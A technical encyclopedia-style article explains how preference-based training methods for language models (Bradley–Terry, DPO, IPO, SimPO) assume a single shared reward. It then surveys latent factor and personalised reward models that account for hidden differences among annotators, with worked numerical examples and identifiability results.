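# Latent factor models of human preferences for training language models

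## Preference data, the single-reward assumption and hidden factors

Latent factor models of human preferences are statistical models that explain people's choices between two answers by unrecorded considerations, called latent factors. Those who train large language models collect such choices in bulk by having annotators read a prompt and two answers and mark the better one, without giving a reason. One annotator may want brevity and another caution, and the same annotator may care most about correctness in a mathematics problem and about warmth in a conversation about grief. The aim is to infer these factors, and how much each one counts for a given person or prompt, from the choices alone. The standard method of training on preferences assumes one scale of quality for everybody, and latent factor models change that assumption while keeping most of the method.

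### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Each preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, a winner y_w and a loser y_l. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a language model already fine-tuned on good examples writes both responses and human labellers pick the one they prefer. People find choosing between two responses easier than writing an ideal answer or scoring responses consistently across items.

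To learn from such choices, researchers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the response is as an answer to x. The chance that y_w beats y_l then depends only on the gap between the two rewards (the sign ≻ means "preferred to"):

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

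The logistic function σ turns any gap in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the probabilities. The model is fitted by finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset.

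### From reward to policy: DPO

A reward function only grades text. The language model that writes it, which the literature calls the policy π, still needs training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward and then adjust the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ∥ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy could drift to odd texts on which the fitted reward is no longer accurate, or settle on a handful of high-scoring answers.

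Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so computing it for a language model is out of the question. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

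r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A reward is therefore a log-ratio between two policies plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's, and both contain the same β log Z(x), so the term that nobody can compute cancels. Write h(y) for log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where π_θ is the policy in training. The loss for one pair is then

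DPO: −log σ(β h(y_w) − β h(y_l))

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly on pairs that the policy's implied reward β h(y) still ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. DPO and its relatives are called offline preference optimisation because they train on a fixed set of pairs, without sampling new responses during training.

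### Two variants: IPO and SimPO

DPO has a weakness where choices are unanimous. If y_w always beats y_l, the Bradley–Terry model can only account for it with an infinite gap in reward, and the policy then gives y_l a probability of zero whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples make this common. Annotators might prefer a response 80% of the time in truth, yet the few who judged it all agreed. Their alternative, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

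IPO: (h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

In IPO, τ plays the role that β plays in DPO. The loss moves the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed, finite target and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one of them always wins, DPO ends at 100% for the winner whatever the value of β. IPO ends at 62% when τ is 1 and at 99% when τ is 0.1, so τ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The original IPO experiments used toy problems with three or four possible actions and no language model.

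SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, changes the reward itself. A model writing text has no reference policy at hand, and what guides its output is roughly the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). DPO's log-ratio can rank a pair correctly while this average ranks it wrongly. After DPO training, Meng and colleagues found the average in the right order on only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore uses the average as the reward, with |y| for the number of tokens in y:

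SimPO: −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ)

Dividing by length removes an incentive to inflate the probability of long answers. The margin γ, usually between 0.5 and 1.5, sets how far the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. The method uses no reference policy and therefore no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from forgetting what it learned earlier.

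"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" compares 7-billion-parameter Mistral models trained with the SimPO, DPO and IPO losses on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. After a correction for length, SimPO's answers won 21.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's, DPO's 15.1% and IPO's 11.8%. The judge was also GPT-4 Turbo, so the ranking reflects one model's judgments. The results suggest that IPO's better theory did not produce better chat models, at least in this set-up.

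### Where a single reward fails

Each of these losses scores a response using only the prompt and the response text, ignoring who the annotator was, as if one person had made every choice. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this assumption among DPO's data problems because it often biases the model towards the majority's preferences.

The single-reward assumption can fail even when every individual obeys Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose a population has two equally common types of user. Type A users give three responses the rewards 4, 2 and 0, while type B users are indifferent and choose at random. Type A users prefer the first response to the second 88% of the time and type B users 50%, so the population average is 69%. The average is the same for the second response over the third. To reproduce both averages, a single reward must fall by 0.80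 at each step, or 1.60 in total, which predicts that the first response beats the third 83% of the time. The true figure is 74%, the average of 98% for type A and 50% for type B.

| Comparison | Type A | Type B | Population | One reward fitted to the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First over second | 88% | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Second over third | 88% | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| First over third | 98% | 50% | 74% | 83% |

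The indifferent half picks either option 50% of the time, so the population's preference for one option can never exceed 75%, however strongly type A feels. A Bradley–Terry model has no such limit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be one itself. Its test multiplies the probabilities of preferring the first option over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Under any Bradley–Terry model, this product equals the product for the three reverse preferences. In the example the two products are 12% and 7%, so no Bradley–Terry model fits the population exactly.

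More data of the same kind does not help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fitting procedure returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the three pairs in the example are equally frequent, the best fit predicts 65%, 65% and 78%, all of which are wrong. If comparisons of the first response with the third are rare, the fit moves towards the last column of the table. What the model learns about people's preferences therefore depends partly on which pairs they were shown.

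Pukdee and colleagues also give a case in which Bradley–Terry holds by construction. If one source generates the winning responses and another independently generates the losing ones, a single reward fits exactly. That reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first source's probability for a response to the second's. Synthetic datasets can meet this condition, but choices by a mixed group of people aren't guaranteed to.

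Returning to an explicit reward model does not solve the problem either, since Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF with a fitted Bradley–Terry reward and DPO have the same ideal optimum whether or not the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. Besides hidden types, a policy with too few parameters can also make DPO's result depend on how often each pair is compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes a toy experiment with three responses and a policy whose single parameter could not express the true rewards. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the first response a probability of 0.21 and the second 0.48. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, the probabilities were 0.47 and 0.21, and the average true reward fell from 1.17 to about 0.90. Sensitivity to pair counts in real training could come from either source.

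In the two-type example, the errors are modest and the three responses keep their order. Errors matter more when types disagree about the order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college and learns from its users' choices. Most users come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The trained assistant therefore mentions the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the information. Income influenced the choices but was not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call any such influence hidden context, and they prove that standard training aggregates preferences over it using the Borda count, a voting rule, rather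 than by average benefit.

### The latent form

The remedy is to give the missing influence a symbol. Let z stand for whatever the data leave out, and let the reward depend on it:

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = E_z[σ(r_z(x, y_w) − r_z(x, y_l))]

For any fixed z, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. E_z is the average over the possible values of z, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, z is A or B with probability one half each, and the formula correctly gives 69%, 69% and 74%. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a slightly different version in which z also includes a person's random slips, so the choice is certain once z is known. Shirali and colleagues keep the logistic function inside the average, as above.

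The hidden factor z can represent different things, and what it represents determines what data a model needs. If z represents a person, it stays the same across all of that person's choices, so a dataset that records who made each choice provides several observations for inferring one value of z. It can also represent a hidden group of users who share a reward function. Shirali and colleagues use groups because learning a separate reward for every individual is impractical with limited data.

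The latent factor z can also describe what a prompt calls for. *Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that infers such factors as discrete codes, and compares a question about how to kill a Python process with one about how to kill a person. The wording is close, but safety should weigh far more in the second. Unlike the other two uses of z, this one overlaps with what an ordinary reward r(x, y) can do, because that reward already takes the prompt as input and a flexible enough network could in principle learn that safety counts for more in some prompts. If the prompt completely determined the weights, a single reward would be enough. A prompt-level z is useful only if it makes that dependence easier to learn or captures uncertainty that remains after reading the prompt.

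Earlier methods handled competing considerations by naming them. In multi-objective methods, people choose objectives such as helpfulness and safety, collect separate feedback on each, and fix the weights w_k in a total reward w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + …. Some methods instead blend several trained policies, or train one policy that takes the desired weights as an input. Gong and colleagues object that all of them need explicit feedback for every objective and weights set in advance, which puts a heavy burden on annotators. Latent factor models need only the overall choice, but each factor they infer is a set of numbers that somebody still has to interpret, so developers lose the clear meaning and adjustable weight of a named objective.

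### UltraFeedback

Much of the work on offline preference optimisation uses *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset in which the considerations behind each preference are named. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models, and collected a response from each, for a total of 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used written criteria, saw all four responses to a prompt together, and gave a rationale for each score. To train a reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores into one number. When the data is reduced to a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response, the four considerations become latent factors, but the original scores still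 exist, so researchers can check inferred factors against them.

The preferences in UltraFeedback all come from a single annotator, GPT-4. They resemble human preferences to a degree. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, and it picked the response that humans had chosen in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Guessing would give 50%. But if a method finds several factors in UltraFeedback, those factors describe how GPT-4's scoring varies across prompts and are no evidence about how people differ from one another.

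### Learning a variable that nobody observed

Training a latent factor model means making the recorded choices probable under the formula with E_z, and that average is often too costly to compute, because z may have very many possible values. Variational inference is the usual way round this. The model has a prior p(z | x), its guess about z before seeing which response won. A second network, the approximate posterior q, looks at the choice as well and proposes which values of z would explain it. If the winner is the shorter and blunter answer, for instance, q shifts towards values of z under which brevity counts. Training then maximises a quantity that is computable and never larger than the log-probability of the choice, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

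log p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y_w ≻ y_l | x, z)] − KL(q ∥ p(z | x))

The first term on the right favors values of z that explain the choice. The second, the KL term, penalizes q for moving away from the prior, which discourages fitting a separate explanation to every pair and also trains the prior to approximate q. The bound is exact when q matches the true distribution of z given the choice. If the policy can explain the choices tolerably well without z, training can bring the KL term to zero by making q equal to the prior. This failure, called posterior collapse, leaves z with no information about anyone's preferences.

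## What pairwise choices can reveal about hidden factors

A dataset of preference pairs that doesn't record who made each choice can establish at most the share of annotators who prefer one response to another for a given prompt. Pukdee and colleagues call these shares the conditional preference distribution and show that they are all the preference information the pairs contain. No amount of such data can distinguish two populations with the same shares, even if their members want very different things.

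### Borda count

A single reward fitted to a mixed population ranks responses by how often they win. The exact quantity is a normalised version of the Borda count:

NBC(y | x) = E_{y′∼D}[p(y ≻ y′ | x)]

The rival responses y′ are drawn from the distribution D, and p is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. A count of 0.7 means that y wins 70% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result covers fitted Bradley–Terry rewards when all pairs are equally frequent. Shirali and colleagues extended it to DPO and to any D.

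The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in the fitted reward r̂(y) makes no difference to the loss, which gives one equation per response:

E_{y′∼D}[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′))] = NBC(y | x)

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right side is the true one. All responses face the same rivals, so one can have a higher predicted win rate only if its fitted reward is higher. In the two-type example above, the best fit predicted win rates of 65% and 78% for the first response's two comparisons, while the true rates were 69% and 74%. Both pairs average about 71.5%. For DPO, the implied reward β h(y) replaces r̂(y), so the responses are ordered by how far DPO raises their probabilities above the reference policy's. The argument assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every response its own reward. IPO has the same tendency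 because its objective is the Borda count.

If people always choose the response they like better, a response's Borda count is also its average percentile in their individual rankings. Someone who slightly prefers a response to all the others counts as much as someone who badly needs it, because both rank it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this neglects a minority with a great deal at stake but also limits the influence of a small group with extreme tastes. Another known weakness of Borda voting is that voters, and therefore annotators, can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

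Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference from average reward with an example involving summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of user. Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
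| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

Medium length has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. It beats a short summary 73% of the time with types A and C and 5% of the time with type B, or 50.3% overall. DPO would therefore favour a length that nobody strongly wants. The margin is so thin, though, that medium length would come last in the Borda count if types A and B gave their favourites 4.3 instead of 4.

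Another of their examples is more robust. Nine users in ten slightly prefer the first response to the second (reward 1 against 0.5), while the tenth finds the first offensive (−10 against 0.5). The first response has a lower average reward, −0.1 against 0.5, but wins 56% of comparisons. It would still win 56% if the −10 were −1,000.

Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose two equally common types give one response the rewards 6 and 3, and a second response 1 and 9. The second has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins a direct comparison. Adding a third response that both types rate at 2 reverses the order, even though the rewards for the first two stay the same. The first response beats the third 86% of the time and the second beats it only 63% of the time, so the first now has the higher Borda count, 0.62 against 0.55.

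To see how often this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and inferred each group's reward for each answer from how many of its members chose it. From these rewards they calculated Borda counts, first with every answer equally likely to appear as a rival and then with other mixtures of rivals. Some other mixture changed the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). For half the questions whose ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the probability from some rivals to others was enough to change it.

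One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the alternatives were equally common, Borda count put the third of four answers first, although each group ranked it only second or third. Average reward put "not at all likely" first. But the two rankings agreed on most questions, possibly because the political groups answered in similar ways. The pairwise choices were calculated from survey answers, and splitting people by party misses disagreements within each party. The test shows that rankings of ordinary opinions can be sensitive to sampling, but it does not show how often this happens in language-model data.

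### What anonymous pairs leave open

If Borda count is an unsatisfactory target, average reward is the obvious replacement, and Shirali and colleagues argue that it is close to the only one. Only gaps in reward affect choices, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards should not change the ranking produced by combining types. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off type does not, because the added constant can change which type is worst off.

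Anonymous pairs do not determine the average. The two populations below choose between the same two responses, and "gap" means the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All have a gap of 0.41 | 70% have a gap of 1.77, 30% a gap of −5 |
| Share choosing the first response | 60% | 60% |
| Average gap | 0.41 | −0.26 |
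| Variance of the gap | 0 | 9.6 |
| Chance that one person, asked twice, picks the first response both times | 36% | 51% |

In both populations, 60% of choices go to the first response, so the data are the same. But on average, population 1 is better off with the first response and population 2 with the second. Any method that uses these data to rank the responses correctly for one population must therefore rank them incorrectly for the other.

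Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for people who choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues proved it for any continuous choice model, including Bradley–Terry. One of their proofs takes an arbitrary population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and adds indifferent people until the original members make up only 1/γ of the total. The average reward of every response stays the same, but almost everyone is now indifferent, so the choices approach coin flips whatever the original ranking was. A method guaranteed to find the right ranking from a fixed amount of data would have to produce opposite rankings from practically the same coin flips.

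Nearly all practical methods minimise a sum of losses over separate anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that no such method can reliably estimate the amount of disagreement either, measured as the variance of the reward gap across types. With enough data, the total loss depends on the population only through the share choosing each response. In the table, that share is 60% in both columns, but the variance is 0 in one and 9.6 in the other.

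### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that estimates a spread of rewards from anonymous pairs. Distributional preference learning gives each response a whole distribution of rewards where an ordinary reward model gives one number. In the simpler of its two versions the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the loss for a pair is

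−log Φ((μ_w − μ_l) / √(s_w² + s_l²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction divides the gap between the two means by their combined spread, and Φ turns the result into the probability that a random draw from the winner's distribution exceeds one from the loser's. The other version replaces the normal curve with probabilities for a fixed list of reward values.

This avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the two draws are independent, as if different people had judged the two responses. A response with a large s then loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones surprisingly often, and this pattern is visible in the shares. But real annotators judge both responses with the same tastes, so the estimated spread is better read as a sign that one fixed reward explains the choices badly than as a measurement of how much people differ.

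It works reasonably well as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. When a model is trained on both halves without labels, the hidden factor is the criterion the annotators used, which the researchers know. They measured r², the proportion of the variation in reward that the text accounts for. The version with normal distributions gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

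Using the spread also made harmful answers less likely to outrank safe ones on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The version with a fixed list of values did so 32% of the time when ranking by the mean, but 13% when ranking by the lowest 1% of each distribution, because harmful answers that were also helpful had a wide spread. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The method does not require knowing what the hidden factor is, and it does not identify it.

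### Two choices by the same person

The last row of the table of populations suggests that we can tell the populations apart if each person makes two choices and the dataset records that they belong together. In population 1, everyone has a 60% chance of picking the first response, so the chance of picking it twice is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In population 2, most people pick it 85% of the time and the rest almost never do, so the chance that a randomly chosen person picks it twice is 51%. Consistent choices within each person, combined with an even split overall, indicate a divided population.

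Shirali and colleagues turn this into an estimate. Let p_u be the probability that a user of type u picks the first response. Let J₁ be the probability that one person picks it twice, and J₂ the probability that the person picks it once and then the other. Then

J₁ = E[p_u²], J₁ + J₂ = E[p_u], and so Var(p_u) = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

Dividing this by the squared slope of σ at the average gap gives an approximate variance of the reward gap. The proposal is to train a model to predict the joint outcome of two different comparisons by the same person, and then to enter one comparison as both inputs. Annotators therefore don't have to answer the same question twice, which would mostly test their memory.

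The conversion approximates σ as a straight line, so it is accurate only when people differ moderately. For population 2, it gives a variance of 2.5 instead of 9.6, even with the true average gap. Two linked choices show that people disagree and roughly how much, but they reveal little about what any individual wants. Shirali and colleagues use the variance estimate to correct DPO's loss.

### Choosing among three responses

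Another option is to ask each person a richer question. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study when the full distribution of preferences in a population is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text:

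r(x, y) = w · ψ(x, y)

The vector ψ describes the prompt and response by features such as relevance and style, and w holds the person's factor weights. The unknown is f, the distribution of w across the population.

| Users | Choices per user | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | One, between two responses | Not f |
| Unlimited | One, among three or more responses | f, under the conditions below |
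| A single user | Many, between two responses, with varied features | That user's w |

The negative result holds because, if half the population has weights w and the other half −w, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever w is. For example, suppose length is the only feature, half the users like long answers and half like short ones, and neighbouring lengths differ by 2 in utility. Any two of a short, a medium and a long answer then split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. But if each user names a favourite among all three, 44% choose the long answer, 44% the short one and 12% the medium one, whereas indifferent users would choose each a third of the time.

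The positive result restates a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. It requires four things besides the linear reward and logistic choice:

- Each user chooses among at least three responses.
- The features of the responses vary freely in every direction around zero.
- A user's weights are independent of the prompts and responses that the user sees.
- The moments m_l = E[‖w‖^l] are finite and do not grow too fast, in the sense that the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l is infinite. Normal distributions satisfy this.

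Independence is plausible when a developer assigns prompts to annotators at random, but doubtful when people write their own prompts, since what they ask about is likely to be related to what they value.

The bottom row of the table follows from simple algebra. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a choice equal w · (ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)), so with as many independent comparisons as features, we can solve a set of linear equations for w. However, this requires the user's choice probabilities, and a single choice is only one noisy draw from the probability for that comparison. A language model can also have thousands of features, and few annotators will answer that many questions.

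Chidambaram and colleagues say binary comparisons are insufficient whenever each user supplies finite data, but they prove a narrower claim. Their counterexample has one choice per user, and it fails if each user makes a second choice. In the length example, the chance that one person picks the long answer over the medium one twice is 40%, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. Asking for a favourite among three responses may help for a similar reason, since it shows that one person preferred the same response to both of the others.

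The experiment used simulated users who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made one choice. It trained policies with EM-DPO, an algorithm that sorts annotators into types during training. For the two opposed personalities, preference accuracy was 58% each with choices among three options, compared with 52% and 55% with choices between two. The third personality did slightly worse with three options, at 63% compared with 65%. Training with the true personality labels and plenty of data gave 71% to 77%. Choices among three options therefore helped where the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed well below the level reached with true labels, even though the types were identifiable in principle.

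### What further assumptions buy

The impossibility results allow for any population, but stronger assumptions make some conclusions possible. One such assumption is that the population has exactly two types, each obeying Bradley–Terry. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that anonymous pairs then determine both types' rewards and their shares of the population, provided there are at least five items. Four items are too few because each type has three free rewards and the population shares add one more unknown, making seven unknowns but only six pairs. With five items, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

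The theorem establishes generic identifiability, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, distinguishes from strict identifiability. Strict identifiability must hold for every possible set of rewards, while generic identifiability allows exceptions that have probability zero if one picks rewards at random. Two exactly opposed types are such an exception. The theorem also assumes that the true choice probabilities are known, so it is compatible with the proof by Shirali and colleagues. As the share of indifferent people in a population grows, its rewards may remain identifiable in principle, but the number of comparisons needed to find them grows without limit. Preference datasets for language models are far from ideal for this purpose. UltraFeedback, for example, has only four responses per prompt.

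A different approach assumes that for every person who deviates from the average reward in one direction, someone else deviates equally in the other. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that under this symmetry, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average reward. If two responses have equal average rewards, the deviations cancel and people split exactly 50–50. Any difference in the averages shifts the split towards the response with the higher one. The method therefore only has to predict which response most people prefer, not how large the majority is. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of wrongly predicted winners, smoothed so that a computer can minimise it.

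The standard loss stays biased even under symmetry. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards and normally distributed features, it recovers a weighted average of people's preference vectors. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over comparisons, where p is their probability of choosing the first response. The loss therefore gives much less weight to people with the firmest views. Someone who is 98% sure of every choice has a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for someone who picks at random.

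The Sign Estimator recovers the order of responses by average reward but not the size of the gaps. The guaranteed bound on its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times the data. Aouad and colleagues tested it on 43,834 pairs of responses and 200 simulated personas, each a language model prompted with a real American's survey answers. The angle between the estimated and true average preference vectors fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the true average ranking fell from about 12% to 8%, although nothing forced the personas to be symmetric. The estimator also outperformed a method that sorted users into two, three or five groups. The summary of the version at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also reports more accurate predictions on real human-feedback datasets.

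Symmetry fails in the cases that make hidden factors worrying. In population 2, the majority has a mild preference and the minority has a strong opposing one, and the Sign Estimator would favor the majority's choice. It would also favor the medium-length summary and the response that one user in ten finds offensive.

A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model is no evidence that people agree. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry can represent the shares if and only if the ratio of "y beats y′" to "y′ beats y" in the data equals a factor for y divided by a factor for y′. This condition depends only on the shares. Populations 1 and 2 both satisfy it, and so does a population of exact opposites, whose shares are all 50%. A poor fit is still evidence that a single Bradley–Terry reward is wrong.

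### Where a latent variable can get its information

These results limit what a designer can expect from z when a model draws a new z for every anonymous pair, independently of the prompt. Such a model can still fit the data better than Bradley–Terry, for instance by reproducing the 75% ceiling in the example with indifferent users. But many different distributions of z would fit equally well, so the inferred factors need not correspond to anything in the population. The evidence lower bound does not help distinguish between these distributions, because it approximates a likelihood that is the same for all of them.

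Learning more requires a model that links z to something recorded in the data. If z belongs to a person, the dataset needs an identifier for each annotator and at least two choices from each, and usually many more to learn much about an individual. If z depends on the prompt, anonymous pairs can be enough, because the shares themselves may vary from prompt to prompt. The factors then describe how the population's choices change with the question, not types of people. If the data have neither repeated choices nor informative prompts, developers can collect richer feedback, such as a favourite among three responses.

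## Shared reward functions with personal weights

When a dataset records who made each choice, a model can give each person their own weights on a small set of shared reward functions. For example, two of the functions might measure brevity and warmth, with one person putting most weight on brevity and another on warmth. Training a separate reward model for each person would typically take thousands of comparisons from that person. Estimating a few weights may take only ten or twenty comparisons, because the model has already learned the shared functions from other people's choices. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict someone's opinion of a film from a few of their other ratings.

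### The linear factor model

The reward of user u is a weighted sum, as in Chidambaram and colleagues' identifiability results, but the features φ are no longer known in advance and have to be learned:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

The function φ gives K numbers for each response, one per latent factor, and these K functions form the reward basis. The user's weights w_u play the part of the latent variable z. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of a choice is

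p_u(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(w_u · d), where d = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)

In practice, φ is a language model whose last layer outputs K numbers instead of one. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions. The version that needs the least compute freezes an existing reward model. Just before its final layer, this model represents the prompt and response as an embedding e(x, y), which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the paper's experiments. Multiplying the embedding by a matrix A gives the factors, φ(x, y) = A e(x, y), so A is the only part of φ that needs training. The second version replaces the matrix with a small neural network, and the third, for developers with more data, also fine-tunes the earlier layers.

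Training adjusts φ and every user's weights together to minimise the average of −log σ(w_u · d) over the recorded choices. This can work with few choices per person because all users share the same small set of factors. The log-odds of users' choices form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. With 1,000 users and 10,000 pairs, the table has 10 million cells, nearly all without a recorded choice. If six factors explain all the log-odds, then six weights for each user and six factor differences for each pair, 66,000 numbers in total, determine the whole table.

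Learning φ and the weights together is difficult because the loss contains products of the two. Training can end at different solutions depending on where it starts. If φ is fixed, finding the weights is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

### A new user with three choices

For someone who was not in the training data, the developer freezes φ and fits only that person's weights, which is ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns. Suppose there are two factors, brevity and warmth, and a new user makes the three choices below. The second and third columns give d, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score on each factor.

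| Choice | Lead in brevity | Lead in warmth | Predicted probability, weights 0.70 and 0.30 | Predicted probability, weights 0.54 and 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | −1 | 75% | 69% |
| Second | −1 | +2 | 48% | 50% |
| Third | +1 | −1 | 60% | 57% |

Without any restriction, these choices have no best-fitting weights. Weights of 3 for brevity and 2 for warmth put the winner ahead in all three pairs, by 4, 1 and 1. Weights of 30 and 20 multiply those leads by ten and fit better, and larger multiples always fit better still. Two common restrictions solve this, and both give brevity at least twice the weight of warmth. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the best fit is 0.70 for brevity and 0.30 for warmth. If they can take any sign but the loss includes a penalty of half their squared length, the best fit is 0.54 and 0.27.

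Three choices are little evidence, though. If the third had gone the other way, the two weights would have swapped values under either restriction. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that methods of this kind estimate each user's weights in isolation and report a single estimate without its uncertainty.

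### Fitting the basis: LoRe and PReF

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) uses the first restriction. Each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so a personal reward is a weighted average of the basis functions. The training loss averages over each user's choices and then sums over users, so someone with ten recorded choices counts as much as someone with a thousand. Bose and colleagues try between 2 and 50 basis functions and keep the number that gives the best predictions of held-out choices.

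LoRe adds very few parameters to a frozen reward model. With ten basis functions and 1,000 users, it needs 10 × 4,096 numbers for the matrix and 10 × 1,000 for the weights, about 51,000 in total. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault in LoRe's released code, so LoRe's published accuracies are poor evidence for the method.

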